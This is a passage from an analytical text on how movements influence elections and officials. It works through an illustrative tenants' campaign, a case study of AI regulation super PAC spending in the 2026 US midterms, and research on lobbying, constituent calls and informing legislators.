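Ohio was an expensive place to test this strategy, because millions of people vote in a Senate election there and most of them vote for their party's candidate. A group with less money does better in contests where few people vote and no candidate has a large lead. Suppose the tenants can get 300 people who would otherwise have stayed home to vote for a candidate who supports lead testing and is running second. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

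| Contest in one district | Other people voting | Supporter trails by | Result with 300 extra votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General election against an incumbent | 10,000 | 2,000 | Loses by 1,700 |
| General election for an open seat | 10,000 | 600 | Loses by 300 |
| Primary against an incumbent | 2,000 | 500 | Loses by 200 |
| Primary for an open seat | 1,500 | 100 | Wins by 200 |

Low turnout makes each vote a larger share of the total. The 300 tenants add 3 per cent to the general electorate and 20 per cent to the voters in the open primary. Low turnout is not enough by itself, though, since a popular incumbent can easily win a small primary.

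Voters in a primary also cannot choose by party, as most do in a general election, because every candidate belongs to the same one. They need some other way to choose, and an endorsement or a leaflet from a group they trust may provide it.

An open seat has no incumbent with a familiar name, established donors and a list of people she has helped. The winner will soon have those advantages, so a group that helps elect her may keep its ally for many years. The retirements in the Tea Party study may therefore be more valuable to a movement than a slightly higher vote share. The tenants cannot choose when a seat opens, so they need to have a candidate ready.

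A small group has the most leverage when opponents such as the landlords aren't paying attention, and it is likely to lose some of that advantage after a few wins.

### Officials who never face a challenge

A group that can afford only a few contests may still influence many officials. Suppose 50 legislators in the tenants' state oppose the lead bill, and the tenants can pay for serious challenges to five of them. They announce that they will choose their targets only from those who vote no. If all 50 vote no, each has a 10 per cent chance of facing a challenge, and most will probably take the risk. If 40 give way, the remaining ten each face a 50 per cent chance. Each legislator who gives way raises the risk for those who still oppose the bill, so the tenants could win 40 votes without campaigning against any of the legislators who cast them.

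The threat to unseat officials depends on sparing those who comply as well as punishing those who don't. If the tenants attack legislators who voted yes, legislators gain no safety by giving way. Wheeler's League rewarded politicians who supported prohibition and punished those who opposed it, whatever their party, so officials knew how to avoid punishment. A failed challenge can also weaken the threat. After Maas won in St Paul, the League said his victory made no difference, but TIME reported that its opponents were jubilant.

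Unspent money can have a similar effect. The newsletter writer Molly White found that Fairshake had $64 million left from 2024 and had raised another $129 million for the 2026 elections. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the group's spending had "rattled some candidates". Suspecting that the industry defeated Brown can be enough to sway a member of Congress who cares more about keeping her seat than about cryptocurrency.

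The best evidence that threats of this kind work comes from the Tea Party rallies. Representatives from districts where the rallies had dry weather were voting more conservatively by the end of 2009, almost a year before the midterm election. They may have feared defeat or concluded that their constituents' opinions had changed. Argument and information can also change incumbents' minds without a threat, and researchers test that with different methods.

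A successful electoral threat is hard to detect because the official gives in and no contest takes place. An analyst who studies only the districts where a group spent money will miss it. But a group can also claim that every friendly vote came from fear, including votes from officials who already agreed with it. The Senate offers a fairer test because a third of its members face election every two years. If fear of a group changes votes, senators whose terms end next should move towards its position more than similar senators with four years left. If both move equally, the shift probably has a cause other than the next election.

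## AI safety spending in the 2026 United States elections

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, opposed each other over the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2026 congressional races. Public First supported candidates who wanted stricter rules for AI companies, while Leading the Future supported candidates who wanted lighter rules, set by the federal government instead of the states. AI safety advocates, who fear that very capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, back Public First, so its record is evidence about whether these advocates can get allies elected to Congress.

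### Two networks and their results

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and borrowed its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group. HR NEWS (2026) reports that it includes a main super PAC, a Democratic affiliate called Think Big, a Republican one called American Mission, and a nonprofit that runs advertisements about policy. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI says the gift was personal. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in OpenAI, gave $50 million. The network says it wants a "national regulatory framework", a phrase the industry generally uses to mean stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

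Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. Their network consists of a nonprofit called Public First Action and three super PACs. It wants the developers of the most powerful AI systems to be open about the risks, and it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. Its best-known donor is Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and competes with OpenAI.

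Much of the advertising was about subjects other than AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned to talk about issues such as economic opportunity and immigration, even if that meant never mentioning AI. One advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted President Trump's praise of her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). A candidate who wins with such advertisements doesn't learn whether voters share her views on AI.

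The table combines NDTV Profit's post-election count with figures from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which analyzes federal spending records. HR NEWS reports the figures from that analysis.

| | Public First | Leading the Future | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending on the midterms | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million | NDTV Profit |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | NDTV Profit |
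| Direct spending on general elections by late October | $1.1 million | $7.4 million | Sledge |

One of the undecided races was for the Senate in Mississippi. Leading the Future's final total should therefore lie between 41 and 43.

Public First's $63 million probably covers much more than advertisements for and against candidates. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's share of that at $27.4 million, which would leave about $23 million for Public First. Policy advertising, gifts to other committees and spending in the last week may account for the remaining $40 million or so.

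### Wins in safe seats

Leading the Future's candidates won at least 85 per cent of the time and Public First's won 59 per cent, but these success rates can't show which network had more influence. Suppose one group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97.5 per cent chance of winning without its help, and eight who each have a 25 per cent chance. It should expect 39 wins plus two, or about 85 per cent of its races, even if its money changes nothing. Suppose a second group backs five certain winners and 12 candidates who each have a 25 per cent chance without its help. It should expect eight wins if its money changes nothing. If it gets ten, or about 59 per cent, it may have gained two allies.

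Leading the Future seems to have resembled the first group. It spread its money widely, including to many candidates in safe seats with little record on AI. By late October, only 31 per cent of its general-election money, or about $2.3 million, had gone to competitive races. Most of its candidates in those races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the most expensive failure, in which two industry committees spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost to a Democrat in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

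A seat that is safe in November may still have had a close primary, and Leading the Future spent most of its money on primaries. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* described three candidates it backed as facing challengers from their own party in reliably Republican districts. Money can matter a great deal in such primaries, as the tenants' primary showed. But some of these candidates were strong favourites. In a Montana primary, a candidate with $877,000 of support from the network beat Al Olszewski by 30 points. Olszewski blamed the money, but given that margin, his opponent would probably have won without it.

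To measure the money's influence, an analyst needs an estimate of each candidate's chances before the spending began. One such estimate exists for the race where the two networks spent the most.

### Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a 2025 state law that requires AI developers to be more open about safety. He ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary decides the seat. In November 2025 Leading the Future named him its first target. In June 2026 he lost the primary to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, with about 35 per cent of the vote to Lasher's 39.

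Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives the main outside spending:

| Source of the money | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy, a Public First super PAC | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
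| DREAM NYC, funded by AI workers and people linked to AI safety | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Lasher | At least $10 million |

NDTV Profit gives a slightly higher figure for Public First, $15 million. On either figure, AI safety groups spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future and still lost. But Leading the Future can't claim sole credit for beating Bores. Bloomberg's money made outside spending on the two sides nearly equal, and Lasher had endorsements from the state's governor and from Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman who had been his mentor.

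Some people think the attack helped Bores. Within weeks of the announcement, Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores had been far from the front of a crowded field and that the attack had boosted his campaign. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin's group favours AI regulation, so he has an interest in telling companies that attacks backfire.

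Polls and betting odds show Bores gaining. His chance of winning on Kalshi, a betting market, rose from 10 per cent in November to 31 per cent on the day before the vote. He trailed by nine points in an April poll. In the May polls the gap was four points or less, and some showed him ahead.

Lasher's odds also rose, from 61 to 68 per cent. In November the two men's combined odds were 71 per cent, leaving about 29 per cent for everyone else. By June the other candidates had lost almost all of that share, and about three-quarters of what they lost had gone to Bores. The attacks may therefore have made Bores the main alternative to Lasher, but bettors never thought they had hurt Lasher.

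The effect of the attacks is also hard to separate from the effects of what followed. The attacks brought Bores national press coverage and a chance to campaign against unpopular billionaires. They also encouraged AI safety donors to spend more than $19 million on him, much of it late in the race. His improvement could have come from any of these, or from ordinary campaigning as voters got to know the candidates. The evidence is stronger for Calvin's view that the attacks did not destroy Bores than for the claim that they nearly elected him.

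Leading the Future also gained little from the replacement. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either side's AI companies. Unlike Bores, he supported a national halt to building data centres, the large computing sites AI depends on. In an article that Encode AI reposted, the commentator Dean Ball said it wouldn't be crazy to argue that the network should have backed Bores. The network's remaining hope was that other politicians would see what had happened to Bores and avoid AI regulation.

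The attack strengthened the industry's opponents, at least for a time. A week after the primary, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group's organisers attributed the surge to anger at the industry's spending against candidates who favour regulation. Brockman later backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, said he would not give again.

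### Two authors of AI laws

Public First had more success with Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, who both won House seats after writing AI laws in their states.

Wiener, a California state senator, introduced a bill in 2024 that would have made developers test powerful AI systems. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The following year Wiener wrote SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose how they manage safety risks and protects employees who report problems. The governor signed it in September 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi’s House Seat* (2025) reports that Wiener formally launched his campaign for Congress the next month. Rutinel joined the Colorado legislature in late 2023 and helped write the state's AI law.

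Both men were already champions before Public First spent money on them, so its campaign money can't have converted them or persuaded them to sponsor their bills, though advocates may have influenced them earlier in other ways. Public First could still help them move from a state legislature to Congress, which matters because Congress can override state AI laws, including the ones they wrote. Whether it gained an ally in either seat depends on who would otherwise have won.

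In San Francisco, Wiener's opponent in November was Connie Chan, a fellow Democrat backed by organised labour. The Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) reports that Nancy Pelosi, who was retiring from the seat after nearly 40 years, endorsed Chan. Wiener led by 55 per cent to 44 with just over half the votes counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. A national swing to the Democrats can't explain his victory, since both candidates were Democrats.

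Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, which may explain why he beat Chan. But he was a prolific state senator, well known for his work on housing and LGBTQ+ rights, and he could probably have won without the money. Chan might also have voted for AI safeguards, but she had not written two major AI bills, as Wiener had, so Public First may have gained a champion rather than an ordinary ally.

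Rutinel first had to beat another Democrat, Shannon Bird, in the primary. The Colorado Sun's *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Democratic primary* (2026) describes the two as agreeing on nearly every issue. Rutinel's main argument was that a Latino should represent a district where about 40 per cent of residents are Latino. Groups that work to elect Latinos spent $3 million to help him, compared with $980,000 from a committee funded by Larsen. A group that works to elect women spent $1.3 million on advertisements attacking him. Colorado Politics' *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Colorado’s 8th CD Democratic primary* (2026) reported that he won with just under 60 per cent of the early count to Bird's 36.

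Larsen's money was a small part of Rutinel's support and Rutinel won the primary easily, so the money probably didn't decide it. In November he beat the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, by about 56 per cent to 41. Evans had won the seat in 2024 by less than one point. Super PACs of all kinds spent more than $32 million on the 2026 race, according to KUNC's *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win* (2026).

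### The Democratic wave

Advertising about AI probably did not cause the shift of about 16 points in Rutinel's district over two years. Democrats made large gains across the country, including in places that had been safely Republican. South Carolina shifted even more, from an 18-point win for Trump to Graham's defeat, and the AI industry spent money on the losing side there.

The candidates' parties offer a better test of how much the money mattered, because each network backed both Democrats and Republicans. If the spending had decided close races, it should have helped candidates from both parties. But in the races cited here, the results followed the candidate's party and not the source of the money. UA.News reports that several of Public First's Republicans lost while its Democrats did better. Leading the Future's Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina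 also lost, despite more than $500,000 in support for each, while its Democrat Jared Moskowitz kept a contested seat in Florida.

The wave can't explain every result. Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC that favours regulation, spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and $300,000 on the challenger who beat him. That is a more promising case of replacement through spending than Rutinel's, but nobody knows how the challenger would have done without the money.

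Comparing similar races would give a better estimate. Suppose forecasters rate 20 House races as even before either network spends anything, and Public First supports the Democrat in ten and stays out of the others. If Democrats win eight races in each group, the wave explains the victories. If they win eight with Public First's support and five without it, the money may have gained three seats. Even then, Public First might have chosen better candidates or known something the forecasters didn't. By 26 October, Public First had spent so little on general elections that this comparison would probably reveal little. Its effect on primaries would need a separate test.

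### Unease about AI and data centres

Many Democrats campaigned against data centres, so the wave overlaps with voters' unease about AI. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. But voters were more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. People also tend to say an issue mattered more often when asked about it directly than when asked to name the issues that mattered.

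CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters also opposed a new data centre in their area but still mostly voted for Republican candidates, so their opposition was rarely a reason to change party.

There is some evidence that it changed other votes. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) presents an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which people who opposed local data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48 per cent to 25. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, so the link is less likely to merely reflect Democrats' greater dislike of data centres. But respondents were surveyed only once, so the results can't show which opinion came first. Some voters may have turned against Trump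 for other reasons and then adopted the position of the candidates they were hearing from.

Voters also approved 40 of 41 local and state measures restricting data centres, by The Conversation's count. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some imposed only approval or zoning requirements. The results still show that opposition was real, and it moved some politicians without help from either super PAC network. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development. He announced a halt to new data centre permits as public anger grew, but still lost his race.

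AI safety advocates can't assume that these voters agree with them. When The Conversation's researchers asked people to explain their opposition, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent the effect on their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. A voter worried about her water supply may not care whether a company tests its systems for catastrophic risks.

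The two causes have even supported opposing candidates. In North Carolina, a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee, who helps lead a commission on AI for House Democrats. The Nation (2026) objected that Foushee opposed a federal ban on new data centres while her challenger, Nida Allam, supported one. The article's writer works with a group that backed Allam, but the objection shows that who counts as an ally depends on the analyst's goal. Public First helped to keep an ally on AI safety rules in office, and in doing so helped to defeat an ally of people who wanted to stop data centres.

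### What Anthropic's gifts could pay for

When Anthropic announced a second $20 million gift to Public First in July, it said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office (Anthropic, 2026). It gave the money for public education and policy work, but many news reports assumed that the money was paying for Public First's election campaigns.

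Anthropic had not mentioned this restriction when it announced the first gift in February. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, it disclosed the restriction only after the publication asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. Tax law separately limits Public First Action, which as a nonprofit of its type may take part in elections only if this is not its main activity. Lawyers usually take that to mean less than half of its spending. Anthropic's stricter condition bars any use of its donations to influence elections.

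Even with the condition, the gifts can let the nonprofit spend more on elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that Anthropic had provided half of Public First Action's $80 million. If the nonprofit had only the other $40 million and spent all of it, it could put a little under $20 million into elections under the usual reading of the tax rule. If it also spends Anthropic's $40 million on education, its total spending rises to $80 million, and it can put almost all of the other donors' money into elections. Those donors could avoid the limit by giving directly to a super PAC, but the super PAC would have to publish their names.

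The line between education and campaigning is also blurred. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking people to call him about AI safeguards. Because it didn't tell them how to vote, the tax authorities might not count it as political activity, though it probably helped Gottheimer. As long as politicians believed that Anthropic was paying for elections, the network could look more dangerous to its opponents than it was, at no cost to Anthropic.

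Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes a separate committee, AnthroPAC, through which Anthropic employees can give to candidates more directly. The committee relies on voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee.

### Whether Public First is a movement

Public First does not fit Amenta and his colleagues' definition of a movement well, because it relies more on large donors than on ordinary citizens. Half of its nonprofit's money came from a leading AI company. By the spring, the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to the super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

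When Anthropic announced its first gift, it argued that the rules it supports would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself (Anthropic, 2026). That is true, but the rules would also apply to its competitors, and a company that already spends heavily on safety may find them easier to meet. HR NEWS reasonably describes the contest as one part of the AI industry against another, with commercial interests on both sides. The residents who organised against data centres in their own towns fit the definition of a movement much better than either network.

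Still, a movement can have rich supporters, and some of Public First's donors seem to belong to the AI safety movement themselves. The six people who had given directly to its super PACs by the spring included Jan Leike, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, and others with links to AI safety groups. The largest disclosed donor among them, the AI policy researcher Michael Cohen, gave $500,000 to counteract the industry's political spending. These donors resemble the feminists inside the federal government in the 1960s, who held good positions in the institutions they wanted to change. If the donors took part in the movement before they had money to give, the movement can claim some credit for what their donations achieved. Anthropic's $40 million is more like help from a powerful ally, which has its own reasons for giving and could stop.

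## Changing the minds of sitting officials

Outside groups spent more than $36 million on the Manhattan primary that Alex Bores lost. A movement without that kind of money can lobby sitting officials, sometimes with little more than a few hundred phone calls. Researchers disagree about what this achieves. Some argue that lobbyists mostly help officials who already agree with them (activation). Others argue that sitting politicians often change sides when the groups behind their party change (conversion). Experiments on legislators and mayors have had mixed results.

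### Helping friends

Lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which would make little sense if their job were to change minds or buy votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by treating lobbying as a gift of labour. A legislator who wants to influence a bill has to draft amendments, negotiate and win over colleagues, and she has too little time and staff for all the issues she cares about. A lobbyist who follows only one issue can give her research, a speech or a count of likely votes, so she does more of what she already wanted to do. The theory also explains why legislators meet research groups that have no money or members to offer them at election time.

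Suppose a sympathetic legislator's office in the tenants' state has 100 hours a month for policy work and spends 10 of them on lead. The tenants write a speech that would have taken her staff 10 hours. In the simplest version of the model, she splits the 10 hours saved in the same proportions as the rest of her time, so one more hour goes to lead and nine go to her other issues. A colleague who already spends half her time on lead would spend five more hours on it. Hall and Deardorff therefore predict that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most.

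Most help also requires some work from the legislator's own office. If the tenants offer an hour of expert work for every hour her staff spend on lead, lead becomes a better use of the staff's time. She might raise their time on lead from 10 hours to 15 by taking five hours from other work. Lead would then get 30 hours of work in total, including the tenants' help.

Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's mind only when she has weak views on the issue, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. They think this combination is uncommon, partly because legislators settle so much in committee or in private. Pressure from constituents can have wider effects. If voters write to their legislators in favor of a bill on lead, a strong supporter will work harder for it, a strong opponent may still vote no but fight it less, and someone near the middle may switch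 sides. Voting records would show only the last of these changes.

This theory supports the mediation model, and the twelve Chilean allies in López Moreno's study fit it. But the evidence for the theory is mainly about whom lobbyists visit, not what changes afterwards, and lobbyists might visit sympathetic officials just because those officials agree to meet them.

### Switching with the party

The political scientist David Karol looks at much longer periods. Like *A Theory of Political Parties*, he treats a party as a coalition of groups, and he studies how politicians manage it. When the coalition changes, sitting politicians can adapt or be replaced, and Karol finds that much of the change in parties' positions comes from incumbents who adapt.

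Karol gives gay rights as one example in *How Does Party Position Change Happen?* (2023). Most politicians in both American parties once rejected the cause, but many Democratic politicians abandoned that position as gay rights activists slowly became more prominent in their party. The movement helped to convert these politicians, though the activists' growing influence in the party may have mattered more than their direct appeals to legislators.

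Politicians may face a smaller penalty for changing position than people assume. *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?* reports two survey experiments in which the penalty varied by issue and shrank over time.

Legislators who leave their party change more. Shor (2025), in *Out of Step, Out of Party*, identified 532 party switches by American state legislators between 1974 and 2024. On average, the switchers moved about two-fifths of the usual distance between the two parties. But legislators choose to switch, and some were probably misfits in their old party, so we can't infer from this average how far a party could move a member who was content where she was.

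Karol's account is compatible with the evidence from Lee and colleagues that a stronger opposing party does not change how a representative votes, because a representative can ignore the other party's strength in her district and still follow a change in her own party. It is also compatible with Hall and Deardorff's account, because the two cover different lengths of time. Tenants who face a vote next month can't rebuild a party's coalition by then, but they can help the legislators who already support them and approach the few who are undecided.

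### Calls and emails from constituents

Daniel Bergan has run two experiments on messages from constituents. In New Hampshire, he randomly chose which state legislators would receive emails in favour of a bill. According to the online essay *Writing Your Representatives*, those legislators received three emails on average, and the campaign raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points. Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) quotes Bergan's suggestion that phone calls might work even better.

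In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) tested the effect of constituents' phone calls on Michigan legislators in 2011. They worked with a health charity that was campaigning for a bill requiring public schools to have an anti-bullying policy, and randomly assigned legislators to receive 22, 33, 65 or no calls over two weeks. A consulting firm phoned voters, described the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. It then connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office.

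Legislators in the groups chosen for calls from constituents were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. A target of 65 calls had no more effect than a target of 22. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a handful of calls may be enough. Bergan and Cole found no reliable difference between men and women or between safe and competitive districts. One of their ten comparisons suggested a difference between the parties, but one result in ten can easily stand out by chance.

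At least one conservative Christian group campaigned against the bill, and some Republicans saw it as a way to promote gay rights. But it got relatively little press coverage, and the parties had not taken clear positions on it. Bergan expects calls to have less effect on better-known and more divisive issues.

An effect of 12 or 20 points is large, even for an obscure bill. If emails, calls, meetings, polls and pressure from party leaders all had effects of this size, legislators' votes would swing wildly from one bill to the next. The Michigan trial also had to be small, because the state has only 148 legislators. Effects detected in small trials tend to be overestimated, because a modest effect rarely stands out from chance in a small group. The two results are good evidence that contact from constituents can change votes, but the true effect is probably smaller than either figure.

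It may also have shrunk since 2011. Sending thousands of messages used to take a lot of work, so a full inbox was a sign that many voters cared. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) points out that technology has made such campaigns much easier, so legislators have less reason to be impressed by the number of messages.

The effect of a lobbying call seems to depend on who makes it. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes a trial by Yan in which a phone call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill. There was some evidence that calls from constituents increased support.

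### Telling officials what voters think

A movement can also show legislators what their constituents want. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans in 2008 about spending proposals that the governor was putting to a special session of the legislature. They gave half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

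Showing legislators accurate polls of their districts helps a movement only where voters agree with it. Suppose 70 per cent of voters in one of the tenants' districts want lead testing and 40 per cent do in another, and both legislators have misjudged which side has the majority. Accurate polls may win the tenants the first legislator's vote and lose them the second's.

Coppock later reanalysed the New Mexico data and claimed that the information had spread to like-minded colleagues, nearly doubling its total effect. He then found a coding error. In a correction to *Information Spillovers*, he concluded that there was not enough evidence that legislators who learned the results indirectly had changed their votes (Coppock 2016).

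Politicians make mistakes about public opinion that a poll could correct. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, asked 3,765 state-level politicians about their constituents' opinions on nine issues. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans most of all. Accurate polls should therefore help liberal causes more often than conservative ones.

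But legislators have to read a poll to be influenced by it. *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2020) describes experiments that offered 2,346 American legislators an online summary of their constituents' opinions. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11 per cent opened it in one experiment and 2.3 per cent in another. Those who did were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought. The New Mexico survey may have worked better because it covered proposals that legislators were about to vote on, whereas Kalla and Porter's summary came from a general 2016 survey.

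Information about voters can also affect officials' own attitudes. In *Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces American Legislators' Support for Undemocratic Practices* (2023), state legislators greatly overestimated how many of the other party's voters held undemocratic views. Those who learned the true figures became less willing to support undemocratic practices themselves. But this was a survey, so it didn't test whether the legislators would act differently.

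Politicians also learn about public opinion from protests. In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Wouters and Walgrave showed Belgian politicians versions of a television news report about a demonstration, varying how many people marched, whether they agreed, how respectable they seemed and how committed they were. When the crowd was large and united, politicians attached more importance to the issue, moved closer to the protesters' position and said they were more likely to act. Respectability and commitment mattered less.

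The politicians' existing views still strongly influenced their answers. But the features of the protest had much the same effect whatever those views were, which suggests that a big, united march could sway opponents as well as friends. The experiment measured what politicians said just after watching a short film, whereas a real demonstration competes with other news, party instructions and opposing groups.

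### Telling officials about the problem

Advocates often assume that legislators would support them if they understood the problem. *The Limits of Lobbying* reports four tests of this assumption. In each, an experienced lobbyist gave randomly chosen state legislators factual information about pending proposals, and the researchers recorded whether legislators publicly supported the proposals.

| Legislators | Who supplied the information | Sign of support | Result |
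|---|---|---|---|
| 81 in a Southern state | A disabled veteran, in person, about bills to help veterans | Cosponsoring a bill | No detectable effect |
| 210 in a Northern state | A private college's lobbyist, by email, about higher-education spending | A tweet | No detectable effect |
| 206 in the same state a year later | The same lobbyist, by email and post | A tweet | No detectable effect |
| 196 in the same state | The president of a colleges' association, by email, about student aid | A tweet | No legislator in either group tweeted |

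The three experiments with tweets are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Legislators hardly ever tweeted about these subjects, so the experiments had little chance of detecting a difference. In the first two, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet but sent the research to only some of them, so the comparison tests the effect of the research sheet, not of the request. Sending the research twice didn't help either, as support was 2.4 per cent among legislators who never received it, 3.2 per cent among those who received it in one year and 1.2 per cent among those who received it in both. The researchers also left out senior leaders, partly because the college's lobbyist needed to contact them in any case. Hall and Deardorff would expect these leaders to be the most useful allies.

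The Southern experiment is more informative. The veteran was a former legislative intern who knew many of the members, and he met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list. A nonpartisan employee of the legislature's veterans' caucus gave the same information to 25 of the 29 on another list. The veteran's meetings had no detectable effect on cosponsorship, while the employee's raised it by about 4 percentage points. The raw difference was more than 10 points, but the employee had by chance briefed legislators on two especially popular bills, and the 4-point estimate adjusts for that.

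Each list had so few legislators that luck may explain part of the gap between the two men. But Zelizer had run a similar trial in the same legislature a year earlier, and the same employee's briefings raised cosponsorship of such bills by about 5 percentage points, compared with an average rate of just under 10 per cent. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators may trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates, even likeable and well-connected ones.

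Lobbying does sometimes work. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and co-authors in which lobbying legislators' staff about an education budget raised the legislators' public support for it by 12 percentage points. But it worked only when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner, not when they met in the capitol. A long dinner gives people time to build trust, though it may also create a sense of obligation.

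Advocates also need to get a meeting first. In an experiment on access to members of Congress, Kalla and Broockman found that people who identified themselves as donors got meetings more easily than ordinary constituents.

Factual briefings had a clearer effect in Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort and co-authors told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that simple reminder letters encourage people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The researchers also found that local officials would pay to learn the results of policy research and changed their beliefs after seeing those results.

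The Brazilian result is impressive because the municipalities changed their actions as well as their words. But it was an easy case, because nearly every mayor wants more revenue, reminder letters are cheap, and no obvious lobby opposes them. The mayors learned from research how to get something they already wanted, whereas the tenants have to persuade legislators to want lead testing and to accept a fight with landlords over it.

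Facts about a problem can also leave officials' opinions unchanged. According to the Niskanen Center's summary of his research, Adam Thal found that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents are struggling financially, but that correcting the mistake did not change their opinions. Their reasons for supporting or opposing welfare may not depend on how many people are poor.

### Why some attempts work better than others

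The calls and emails changed votes, while the research sheets produced hardly any tweets, even though a tweet might seem easier to get from a legislator than a vote. A likely reason is that legislators have to make a choice when a bill comes to the floor, and a few calls can sway someone who has no strong view. Tweeting and cosponsoring are optional, so the advocate has to get a busy person to do something extra.

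That also makes it misleading to compare percentage-point gains across different actions, such as cosponsoring and voting. Five points is a big increase when legislators cosponsor fewer than 10 per cent of bills, but a modest one if half the chamber already planned to vote yes. A 5-point gain in votes can still help the tenants more, because cosponsoring a bill doesn't make it law.

Legislators are probably easier to move on obscure issues, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Each trial covered one issue or a few similar ones, and the trials differed in many other ways. The veterans' bills attracted no other lobbying during the experiment, which should have made legislators easier to persuade, but the veteran still failed. Obscurity may help a movement only if legislators also have some reason to listen to the messenger.

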